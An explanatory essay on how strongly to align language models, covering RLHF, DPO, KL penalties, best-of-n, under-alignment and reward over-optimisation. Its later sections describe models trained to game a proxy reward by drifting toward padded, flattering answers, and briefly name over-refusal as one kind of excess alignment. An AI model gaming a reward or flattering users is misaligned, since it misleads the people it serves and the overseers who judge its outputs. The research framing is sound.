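# How far to align a language model: the balance between too little and too much

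## Base models, alignment training and how its strength is set

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers train it in two phases. In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text, which produces a base model. In alignment training, developers use examples, human preferences or rules to steer the base model towards the answers people want. The result is an aligned model, which many papers call "instruction-tuned" or "post-trained". Developers choose how much alignment training to apply, and they can apply too little or too much.

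OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, an aligned version of the company's base model GPT-3. OpenAI gave both models the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 continued with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old", followed by similar requests about relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT gave an answer that begins "People went to the moon, and they took pictures of what they saw".

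GPT-3's continuation is good by the standard of its training, because a line like that prompt could easily appear in a list of similar exercises. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained that GPT-3 guesses at a pattern as though the prompt were "text on a random webpage". The continuation also does not show that GPT-3 lacked the knowledge to answer. OpenAI described InstructGPT's training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, since this training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pre-training and so could teach the model little that was new.

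How much a base model needs alignment training depends on the model and on the prompt. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026), which draws on 120 pairs of base and aligned models, tested several wordings of the same question. Base models put about 90% of their probability on tokens that name a decision when the prompt ended in a rigid data format with a slot for one, but less than 10% when the ending was looser. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen3 base models often write orderly, informative replies with numbered steps, while Meta's Llama-3 base models tend to repeat generic definitions or echo the prompt.

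One likely reason for the difference is that recent base models are less raw than GPT-3 was. Many developers now add a stage called mid-training. *Position* (2025), a critique of reasoning tests on base models, describes it as a late part of pre-training that uses a smaller and usually more specialised set of texts. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), a growing number of mainstream models are trained on some instruction data at this stage. So a base model released today may already answer the moon-landing question, and comparisons of models before and after alignment training have a different baseline than they did in 2022.

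### The stages of alignment training

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. People, or a stronger model, write answers to a collection of prompts, and training raises the probability of those answers token by token. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but the text now consists of requests paired with good replies in a fixed chat layout, and the scoring typically counts only the tokens of the reply. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of the small open model OLMo 2 1B, uses this scoring method. The example sets have grown large. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's account of how it built a family of open models, lists about 2.27 million prompts for the supervised stage of its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Most of the answers come from other language models.

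Good example answers are expensive when experts have to write them, and people find it easier to choose between answers than to compose one. The next stage exploits this by training a reward model: a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked paid labellers to pick the best of four texts, because people had struggled in early trials to give consistent scores on an absolute scale. Most later work uses pairs. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the scores to choices as follows:

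probability that people prefer A to B = exp(reward of A) / (exp(reward of A) + exp(reward of B))

If answers A and B have equal rewards, people are predicted to choose each half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, they choose A about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change these predictions, because they depend only on the differences between rewards.

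The learned score is a proxy reward. Training maximises it in place of true quality, meaning what people value in an answer, and the two can differ even before training begins. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another on only about 60% of four-way choices, where guessing gives 25%, and with their hired labellers on 38% to 46%. Their model for summarising news articles learned to copy whole sentences from the article 98% of the time. Labellers still preferred its summaries to the human-written ones for 84% of the articles, possibly because copied sentences are quick to check for accuracy. The reward model had learned the labellers' preferences, which differed somewhat from what the researchers wanted it to learn.

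Reinforcement learning then uses the reward model to train the language model. The language model writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, for years usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), raises the probability of answers that scored well and lowers that of answers that scored badly. The model learns from its own attempts rather than by imitating correct answers, so it can drift into kinds of text that no labeller saw. The combination of human comparisons, reward model and reinforcement learning is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

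Much current training replaces the learned score with a checker wherever one exists. For *Olmo 3*, the reward for a mathematics problem is 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise, and programming answers have to pass tests. Only general conversation is scored by another language model. A checker is harder to fool than a learned score, but it is still a proxy, because a correct final answer can follow an explanation that nobody could understand.

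Direct preference methods don't use a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known one, DPO. It needs a set of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and a frozen copy of the starting model. For each pair, DPO computes how much more probable the preferred answer has become than it was under the frozen copy, does the same for the rejected answer, and adjusts the model to widen the gap. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order count for more. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. The model doesn't have to generate new answers during training, so DPO is much simpler to run than reinforcement learning and takes much less computation.

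Developers often use several of these methods in a row, and the methods are not interchangeable. *Olmo 3* reports that further supervised fine-tuning on answers from a larger model, Qwen3 32B, lowered the average over ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5. Pairing the same answers with worse ones from the tiny Qwen3 0.6B and running DPO on the pairs instead raised the average to 72.9. The model could still learn from the contrast between better and worse answers after imitating the better ones had stopped helping. In a separate comparison, with one run per setup, supervised fine-tuning alone scored 70.1, adding DPO raised the score to 72.7, and adding reinforcement learning after that raised it to 74.1.

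### KL divergence and the coefficient β

Any of these methods can move a model a short way from its starting point or a long way. The standard measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, from the reference model, which is the starting model that training treats as its anchor (usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning). Write π for the model in training, ρ for the reference model and y for an answer. Then

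KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / ρ(y)),

with the sum running over all possible answers. The logarithm is the natural one, and the unit is the nat. Suppose the reference model splits its probability evenly between two answers, and the trained model gives them 90% and 10%. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. Identical models have a divergence of zero.

KL divergence is asymmetric because it averages over the trained model's answers. If the reference model gives two answers equally often, a trained model that gives only one of them has a divergence of only log 2, about 0.69 nats. A model that always gives an answer the reference model would produce one time in a million has a divergence of almost 14 nats. A model can therefore lose much of its variety with only a small increase in KL, while text that is very unlikely under the reference model increases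 it a lot.

The usual training objective sets the proxy reward r against this distance:

maximise (expected r) − β · KL(π ‖ ρ)

The KL coefficient β is the weight on the penalty, and a smaller β allows stronger alignment training. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the mathematics to control theory of the mid-2000s, and in 2017 Natasha Jaques and colleagues applied a KL constraint to a model that generates music. Ziegler and colleagues then combined it with a reward model learned from human choices on a large pre-trained language model, and later work adopted this form. They used the penalty for three purposes. It preserves some randomness in the answers, and it keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are meaningful. In their style tasks it also supplied part of the goal, because labellers judged only whether a continuation was cheerful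 or vividly descriptive, and the penalty kept it coherent and on topic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still uses the same objective and justifies the penalty by the risk that the model will exploit errors in the reward model.

The objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the ideal aligned model is

π(y) = ρ(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. At β = 0.5, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by exp(1/0.5) = exp(2), or about 7.4.

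Suppose the reference model gives one answer 10% of the time and a rival answer 90% of the time, and the rarer answer has a reward 1 higher. The rarer answer's share rises to 15% with β = 2, to 45% with β = 0.5, and to more than 99.9% with β = 0.1. The solution approaches the reference model as β grows without limit, and as β shrinks towards zero it puts all its probability on the answers with the highest reward, however small their lead. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) says that too large a β leaves the model barely aligned, while too small a β lets it overfit the reward at the expense of coherence.

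Three consequences of the formula matter later. First, an answer with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability, so the ideal solution only shifts probability among answers the reference model could already give. Second, only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Third, two answers with equal rewards keep the relative probability they had under the reference model, whatever β is. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) stresses this last point for training with checkers, where every correct solution earns the same reward. If the reference model favours one correct method over another by nine to one, so does the ideal solution.

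DPO comes from solving the same formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β · log(π(y) / ρ(y)) + β · log Z. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z term cancels. The result predicts human choices from the two models' probabilities alone, and Rafailov and colleagues train the language model directly on that prediction. DPO has no explicit penalty, but β still sets how far the model should move for a given strength of preference.

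The value of β alone gives little indication of how far training will move a model from its reference model. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts, and found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference model. For their style tasks, they therefore set a target distance, 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 for cheerful text, and adjusted β during training to reach it. Values are even harder to compare across methods. The OLMo 2 run in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* uses both a β of 5 for DPO and a KL coefficient of 0.01 for reinforcement learning. Its version of DPO divides by the length of the answer, so for a 500-token answer a β of 5 acts like 0.01 in ordinary DPO. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) searched values between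 0.01 and 0.3 for ordinary DPO and mostly between 0.3 and 3 for related methods.

The KL penalty is also an estimate, since programs can't sum over all possible answers and must calculate it from the ones the model generates. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) showed that the penalty's effect depends on the choice of estimator and on whether it goes into the reward or directly into the training loss. With the simplest estimator in the loss, the push back towards the reference model averages out to zero, whatever the value of β. In the paper's experiments, this setup made training unstable, and putting another common estimator in the reward made training collapse.

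Some developers now drop the KL penalty. *Olmo 3* omits it from the reinforcement learning stage, calls this common practice, and reports that it caused neither over-optimisation nor instability. But in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), a standard algorithm collapsed without the penalty when the reward arrived only at the end of a sequence, though those models were trained from scratch and the penalty tied them to their own recent behaviour. *ARMOR* (2026) addresses reasoning runs in which the training reward keeps climbing while accuracy on held-out problems collapses. Training without a penalty still has limits, because the algorithm caps the size of each update and someone decides when to stop.

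### Other settings that decide how far

The number of training steps is the simplest of these. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that without a penalty the KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. In their experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect on quality as stopping early, although they warned that this might depend on other settings. Some methods tolerate more steps than others. The *Olmo 3* team trained its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model for 750 steps of reinforcement learning and later extended the run to 2,300, stopping for lack of computing power while scores were still improving. For DPO, the team found early stopping important and tuned the amount of data. The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, also matters. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), a study of training one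 model on another's predictions, it had more effect than any other factor on how much the model forgot.

The mix of training examples determines how far alignment training moves a model and in which direction. Safety prompts, which teach a model when to refuse, make up about 4% of the supervised data for the smaller *Olmo 3* reasoning model and about 6% of its DPO data, and the reinforcement learning data have no safety category. A larger share of safety data does not necessarily hurt other abilities. When the team added safety examples to a small trial mix of reasoning problems, the average over nine benchmarks rose from 39.2 to 40.9, though one coding score fell from 35.4 to 31.7. Much of the gain came on tests of chat and instruction-following, which suggests that the safety examples also taught the model to hold a conversation.

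Best-of-n sampling changes the answers without changing the model. The reference model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. The KL has a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula follows from ranking the answers. Let u be the share of the reference model's answers that score below a given answer. For one random answer, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n, it has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of that density gives the formula, provided ties are rare. At n = 16 the result is about 1.8 nats. Because the logarithm grows slowly, Gao and colleagues needed n = 60,000 to reach about 10 nats. Each final answer takes as much computing time as generating n answers.

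Weight interpolation works on the finished product. It averages the parameters of the model before and after alignment training, number by number:

new parameters = (1 − λ) × parameters before + λ × parameters after

Setting λ = 0 gives the earlier model, λ = 1 gives the aligned one, and values in between give weaker versions of the alignment training without another training run. Liu and colleagues studied a similar method that blends the two models' next-token scores instead of their parameters. They proved that a blend with share λ equals a model trained with β/λ in place of β, provided the blend is over whole answers and training reaches its ideal solution. Blending token by token only approximates this. When the prompt asked how to make a fake credit card, the output was instructions at λ = 0 and a firm warning at λ = 1. At λ = 10, far past the aligned model, the warning began to lose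 its spacing and coherence. Blending scores requires running two models at once. Averaging parameters takes less computation but performed somewhat worse in their tests.

### Why KL cannot compare methods

KL is a useful measure of the strength of alignment training within one method, but it doesn't put best-of-n and reinforcement learning on a single scale. Gao and colleagues found regular curves of quality against KL for each method separately. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain in quality, and it also needed more KL before quality began to fall. Ziegler's team set a target of 10 nats when training a model to write cheerful text. Picking the best of 60,000 samples gives the same KL, but that doesn't mean the two procedures change the model's behaviour equally.

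Best-of-n gains reward with little KL because it only selects on reward. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, proved that in a simplified setting, with independent tokens and a reward that adds up over them, best-of-n approaches the best possible tradeoff between reward and KL as answers get longer. Reinforcement learning updates the parameters repeatedly, each update building on the last, and some of the resulting change is unrelated to reward. For example, a harmless habit of phrasing that adds 0.02 nats of KL per token would add 10 nats over a 500-token answer without making the answer better or worse.

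A small KL means a model has changed little on average, but it doesn't show what has changed. Suppose a model refuses 1% of requests on a sensitive subject before training and all of them afterwards. The KL on that subject is log 100, or about 4.6 nats. If the subject accounts for 1% of prompts and nothing else changes, the average over all prompts is under 0.05 nats. Gao and colleagues note more generally that a very small but well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while keeping the KL small.

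### Five meanings of "too much alignment"

The complaint that a model has had too much alignment training can refer to any of five effects. Over-optimisation is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while true quality falls. An alignment tax is a loss of ability caused by alignment training. Poor calibration means that the model's stated or implied confidence no longer matches how often it is right. Diversity collapse means that the model's answers narrow to a few typical ones when many would be good. Over-refusal means that the model refuses a harmless request, or hedges or dilutes its answer.

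## What goes wrong with too little alignment

A model is under-aligned when it could do what the user wants but doesn't. To the user this looks the same as a lack of ability, but the remedies differ. A model without the ability needs more pre-training or a larger network, while an under-aligned model needs a better prompt or alignment training. One way to tell the two problems apart is to reword the request, or briefly train the model on examples that don't contain the missing knowledge, and see whether a good answer appears.

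The most familiar problem is that the model continues a prompt instead of answering it, as GPT-3 did with the moon-landing request. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the full account of InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed GPT-3 a short Python function and asked what one of its lists was for. GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options and picked none of them, though it did answer the question on about half of its attempts. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, list similar problems in base models generally: repeating the question, inventing further questions, adding background, and giving rambling, unhelpful answers.

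Complying with harmful requests fits the definition less neatly, because the model does exactly what the user asked when it should have refused. In the fake credit card example, Liu and colleagues also tried weak alignment training, with λ = 1/6. The reply began with a disclaimer about not condoning crime, but still gave a general overview. In this one example, weak training was enough to change the model's tone but not to make it refuse. Training a model to follow instructions can make this problem worse. Ouyang and colleagues found that when a prompt explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

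A model can also remain under-aligned after alignment training because the penalty weight β was too large. The rarer the wanted behaviour is in the reference model, the smaller β has to be. Suppose a good answer earns a reward of 1 and every other answer earns 0. If the reference model gives the good answer 30% of the time, a β of about 0.33 raises that share to 90% in the ideal solution. If it gives the good answer only 1% of the time, reaching 90% takes a β of about 0.15, and a β of 0.5 raises the share to only 7%.

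Ouyang and colleagues ran into this problem when they raised the KL coefficient to restore some benchmark scores that training had lowered. The reward fell significantly, and the scores never fully recovered. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, found a similar tradeoff in a one-layer network that learned to find paths through a graph. The KL penalty preserved the variety of the network's answers but somewhat reduced their accuracy.

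### The InstructGPT comparison

The best-known measurement of under-alignment dates from 2022. OpenAI hired 40 screened contractors to write example answers for supervised fine-tuning, which used about 13,000 prompts, and to rank models' answers to 33,000 prompts for training the reward model. Reinforcement learning used 31,000 prompts. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out early versions of InstructGPT. OpenAI trained models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, all with GPT-3's architecture, and tested them on prompts from customers who had contributed none of the training data.

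The contractors preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85 ± 3% of the time. That figure fell to 71 ± 4% when Ouyang and colleagues added worked examples to GPT-3's prompt. The better prompt closed part of the gap between the models, but most of it remained.

A separate group of contractors who had produced no training data showed similar preferences, which suggests that the result wasn't only due to the training copying the first group's tastes. The team also repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, since prompts written for InstructGPT might have favoured it, and the results changed little.

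The contractors measured how useful the outputs were to OpenAI's customers, and GPT-3's outputs were often not attempts at an answer. The result doesn't show that the small model had more knowledge than the large one. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than even a GPT-3 of its own size.

The choice of training examples also mattered. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two big collections of standard language tasks rewritten as instructions. These models were only about as good as GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt, and the contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. The team thought this was because such collections favour tasks that are easy to grade, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what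 customers wanted. A model can therefore have plenty of instruction training and still be under-aligned for the people who use it.

### Ignoring the required format

Llama and Qwen base models also differ in whether they follow a required format. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests fact-checking on 4,392 claims about news events of November 2025. The model reads a claim and some evidence, and must give its verdict as "Real", "Fake" or "Ambiguous" inside double square brackets. The overall score averages accuracy and F1, which weights the three labels equally, across different amounts of evidence and two ways of marking.

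| Model | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.14% | 49.96% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.10% | 63.62% (hybrid) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 53.93% | 1.30% (hybrid), 69.46% (instruct) |

When given the fullest evidence, the Llama base model judged 3.12% of claims correctly, while guessing would have got about a third right. Ignorance of the news can't explain a score that far below guessing. Xu and colleagues attribute it mainly to format, because the model kept writing context or unrelated text instead of giving a label.

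They also conclude that the base model had the knowledge all along. That is plausible, but the test doesn't establish it, because a reply without a label doesn't show which label the model would have chosen. Comparing the probabilities the model gave to the three labels would have tested its knowledge more fairly. The larger Llama-3.1-70B base model shows why this matters, since it mostly produced readable labels but nearly always the same one, so its accuracy was about 33%.

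The figure for Qwen3-8B-Base may be wrong. All of its component scores are identical to those the paper elsewhere reports for a different model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, so one of the two sets is probably a copying error. The contrast with Llama doesn't depend on this figure, because the larger Qwen base model also scored far above chance.

Xu and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pre-training data contain richer and more structured reasoning. The instruction data that many developers now add in mid-training would have a similar effect. A model that has read many questions that specify a format, each followed by a reply in that format, can follow such an instruction by predicting the most likely text. This remains a conjecture, because the Llama and Qwen models differ in much more than their data. Testing it would require training the same network with and without the instruction-like text.

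Format failures also occur in models trained beyond the base stage. The hybrid Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 1.30%, probably because the prompt didn't suit its chat layout. Kimi-K2-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length, scored 1.76% when the test cut replies off at 128 tokens and 54.60% when it allowed 1,024. A score near zero on a test with a strict format is a reason to read the replies before drawing conclusions about the model.

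### How little training is enough?

If an under-aligned model already has the ability, a small amount of training might be enough to bring it out. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and alignment training teaches it which of the many formats it has seen to use with people. A format is much simpler than a body of knowledge, so a small set of examples should be enough to teach it.

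"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested the conclusion by fine-tuning Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from online forums and how-to articles, and the team wrote most of the rest. The prompts were varied, but the answers shared one style. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers rated the resulting model's answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of the same LLaMA model trained on 52,000 examples. In experiments on a smaller model, better answers and more varied prompts helped, but up to 16 times as many examples of the same kind did not.

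LIMA needed even fewer examples to handle conversation. Its original 1,000 training examples contained no dialogues, and it failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten test conversations. With 30 dialogues added, it failed on 1 of 46.

Lin and colleagues looked for direct evidence of the second premise. They had aligned models answer 1,000 prompts and checked, at each token, what the corresponding base model would have predicted from the same preceding text. The aligned model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens it ranked lower mostly concerned style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot". They then gave the base models a system prompt and three worked examples before each request, without further training, a method they named URIAL. In their tests, base models with URIAL matched or beat the aligned versions of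 Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B.

The token comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. At every step the base model is given the text the aligned model has written so far, so the figures show that it can continue a good answer but not that it would start one. In the three pairs of models compared in detail, 5% to 7% of the aligned model's tokens fell outside the base model's top three choices. That is 10 to 14 tokens in a 200-token answer, and one of them may be the "cannot" that makes the answer a refusal instead of a set of instructions.

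Preference evidence is also flawed, because judges can reward style over substance. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) trained one copy of a base model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and other copies on 1,000 examples of a single task, either school mathematics or multi-step reasoning questions. The task-specific training gave much better results. Yet when GPT-4o judged the mathematics answers using LIMA's own judging instructions, it preferred the LIMA-trained model, even though many of that model's answers were wrong. LIMA's win rates are therefore weak evidence of whether 1,000 examples can bring out a model's ability to reason.

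### Measuring how much has to be added

Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the hypothesis, which doesn't specify how good the answers must be or how much training counts as a little. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced both with numbers. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with parameters θ, they define

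C(T at δ, given θ) = length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or extra parameters, which all count towards its length, but standard software libraries don't. No method can compute the true minimum length. The team therefore tried many programs and recorded the best score at each length, which gives an upper limit on how much information the task requires.

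Very short programs raised the pre-trained models' scores substantially. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, none of the three models got more than 29.6% right without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. Another of about 500 bytes raised the 7-billion-parameter version's score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations. The shortest useful programs were prompts with worked examples, as in URIAL. Longer programs that trained the model on a small set of examples did better, and the longest, which added new parameters, did best.

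The last part of the improvement required much larger programs. A program of about 150 kilobytes took the larger Olmo 3 to 78.4% on GSM8K, and even the longest programs hardly improved on that. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, reached its best score of 58.4% only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself. Starting from the aligned SmolLM3, the team reached 82.8%. The aligned models had seen training data for this test, which may explain part of the difference, but the difference is still hard to reconcile with the claim that alignment training adds almost nothing except format.

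IFEval checks whether a model follows explicit constraints, such as a required length. The smaller Olmo 3 needed five times as much information to reach its best score on this test as it did for mathematics. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that retraining only a model's output layer was not enough for reasoning tasks, and concluded that alignment for reasoning was not superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues re-examined this argument and showed that retraining the output layer is an inefficient way to adapt a model, because other programs were both shorter and more accurate.

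The hypothesis holds well for conversational style and for getting usable translation or school mathematics from a good base model. It fails for the highest scores in mathematics, and LIMA's safety results were mixed. Trained with 13 safety examples, LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but it gave advice on sedatives to a user who planned to drug a neighbour's dog.

A small training set can also teach a rule that works only on similar material. Laubrock (*Represented but misread*, 2026) trained the open model OLMo 2 7B to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text, using 2,000 correctly labelled news items mixed into ordinary conversations. Laubrock scored the answers with d′, which measures how well they separate the two kinds of text. Zero is chance, and a negative value means the model tends to mistake each kind for the other. On new articles of the same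 kind, d′ was 4.28, compared with 0.13 after training with random labels. On textbook summaries it was 1.39. On short chat messages it was −0.58, because the features that distinguish AI-written news don't distinguish AI-written chat in the same way.

### Solved but never stated

Suppose a base model works through a mathematics problem correctly and then starts another without stating the answer. An automatic checker would give it no marks. This is still under-alignment, because a reader could find the answer in the working.

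Deciding is harder when the text doesn't contain the answer. Laubrock asked six base models whether negated statements about geography, such as "Paris is not in Spain", were true. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, perfectly separated the true statements from the false ones in all six. Qwen3 and OLMo 3 also answered perfectly. But OLMo 2 scored a d′ of only 0.80, where the maximum was 4.54, and Apertus, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored −0.88. Both answered "False" almost every time, but that alone can't produce a negative score. d′ depends on whether a model leans further towards "True" for true statements than for false ones, so Apertus's negative score means it leaned further towards "True" for the false ones.

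This probably happened because these two models were tracking whether the city and the country belong together and ignoring the "not". Supervised fine-tuning raised OLMo 2 to 3.36 and Apertus to the maximum. The same training changed little on plain factual statements, where the base models' answers were already close to what a probe could extract. This is consistent with alignment training mainly helping a model use information it already has.

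This may not be a case of under-alignment, however. The probe learned from labelled examples, so it shows that the base model contained the information, but not that the model could use it. Fine-tuning also changed how this model represents a negated sentence, not just the format of its answers. When Laubrock copied the fine-tuned OLMo 2's internal states for the words of the statement into the base model at layer 12 of 32, this alone produced 82% of the improvement. The fine-tuning was also extensive, using about 940,000 conversations, of which some 2,700 asked the model to judge whether a statement was true. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a few examples would have been enough, or whether OLMo 2 had to learn something about the word "not".

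## When more training on a reward makes answers worse

Over-optimisation occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality falls. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes a worse guide to what it measures once people aim at it. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about the problem in British monetary policy in 1975. Alignment training is prone to over-optimisation because the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely regardless of why they score well.

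### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference model usually gives a rambling answer, sometimes a plain and useful one, and occasionally a padded one that flatters the user. The reward model correctly scores the useful answer above the rambling one, but it scores the flattering answer highest.

| Answer | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True value |
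|---|---|---|---|
| Ramble | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain and useful | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Padded and flattering | 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.2 |

The formula for the ideal solution gives the following results as β shrinks and training gets stronger:

| β | Ramble | Useful | Flattering | Average proxy reward | Average true value | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0 |
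| 1 | 44% | 42% | 14% | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 52% | 28% | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 0.25 | 2% | 40% | 58% | 1.27 | 0.51 | 1.55 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 3% | 97% | 1.48 | 0.23 | 2.80 |

At first, training mostly takes probability away from the ramble. Both of the other answers are better, so the true value rises even though the flattering answer's probability grows fastest. The true value peaks at about 0.59, near β = 0.4. By β = 0.25 hardly any ramble is left, and further training can only replace the useful answer with the flattering one. At β = 0.1 the model is worse than before training, but a developer who watched only the proxy reward would have seen it rise steadily, almost to its maximum of 1.5.

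### Human judges and over-trained summaries

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave an early demonstration of this with human judges in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, using a reward model learned from labellers' choices and a KL penalty. To test how far they could optimise against an early version of the reward model, they trained several models with different values of β, the weight of the KL penalty. Labellers then compared each model's summaries with those written by the posts' own writers.

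Light training improved the summaries. As training got stronger, labellers' preferences fell further below the reward model's predictions, and eventually the relationship reversed, so that people liked higher-scoring summaries less. One of the over-trained models had a KL of 250 nats. In the main experiments, which used moderate training, labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the original writers' summaries 61% of the time. They preferred those of a supervised model ten times its size 43% of the time.

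Stiennon and colleagues also found that their later reward models were biased towards longer summaries. They had people improve summaries with small edits. When the edit also made the summary shorter, human evaluators preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model gave it the higher score only 62.6% of the time. Strong training on such a reward pushes a model towards padding.

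A cruder proxy fails earlier. ROUGE, an older automatic measure, counts the overlap in wording between a summary and one written by a person. When the team used best-of-n sampling to pick summaries by ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with a reward model. ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs of summaries from supervised models. On pairs from models trained with human feedback, its agreement fell to about 50%, the level expected by chance, while the reward models agreed with labellers 62% of the time. A proxy's accuracy therefore depends on the answers being compared, which alignment training changes.

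### Measuring the curve with a gold reward model

Tracing the whole curve with human judges would take an enormous number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter network from the InstructGPT project, and defined true quality as its score. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, with the higher-scoring answer in each pair marked as the winner. The team held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded the proxy and gold scores along the way.

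Write d for the square root of the KL divergence. The gain in gold score, R, followed two formulas:

best-of-n: R = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b come from fitting the curves, and b is unrelated to the KL coefficient β. Roughly, a sets how fast quality improves at the start, and b sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce that improvement.

Setting the slope to zero gives the peak of each curve. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). If a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, quality peaks at d = 2, which is 4 nats or about 150 samples per prompt, with a gain of 1. The gain falls back to zero at d = 4, which is 16 nats or about 24 million samples per prompt.

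For reinforcement learning, quality peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gain is b · d. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak is at about 7.4 nats with a gain of 1.36, and the gain falls to zero by about 55 nats. Small improvements in the reward model can move the peak substantially. If b drops from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak moves to about 20 nats and its gain rises to 1.79.

The formula for best-of-n has passed a stricter test than the one for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the starting point, because its slope there is infinite. They kept it because the alternatives they tried either predicted worse or needed an extra constant.

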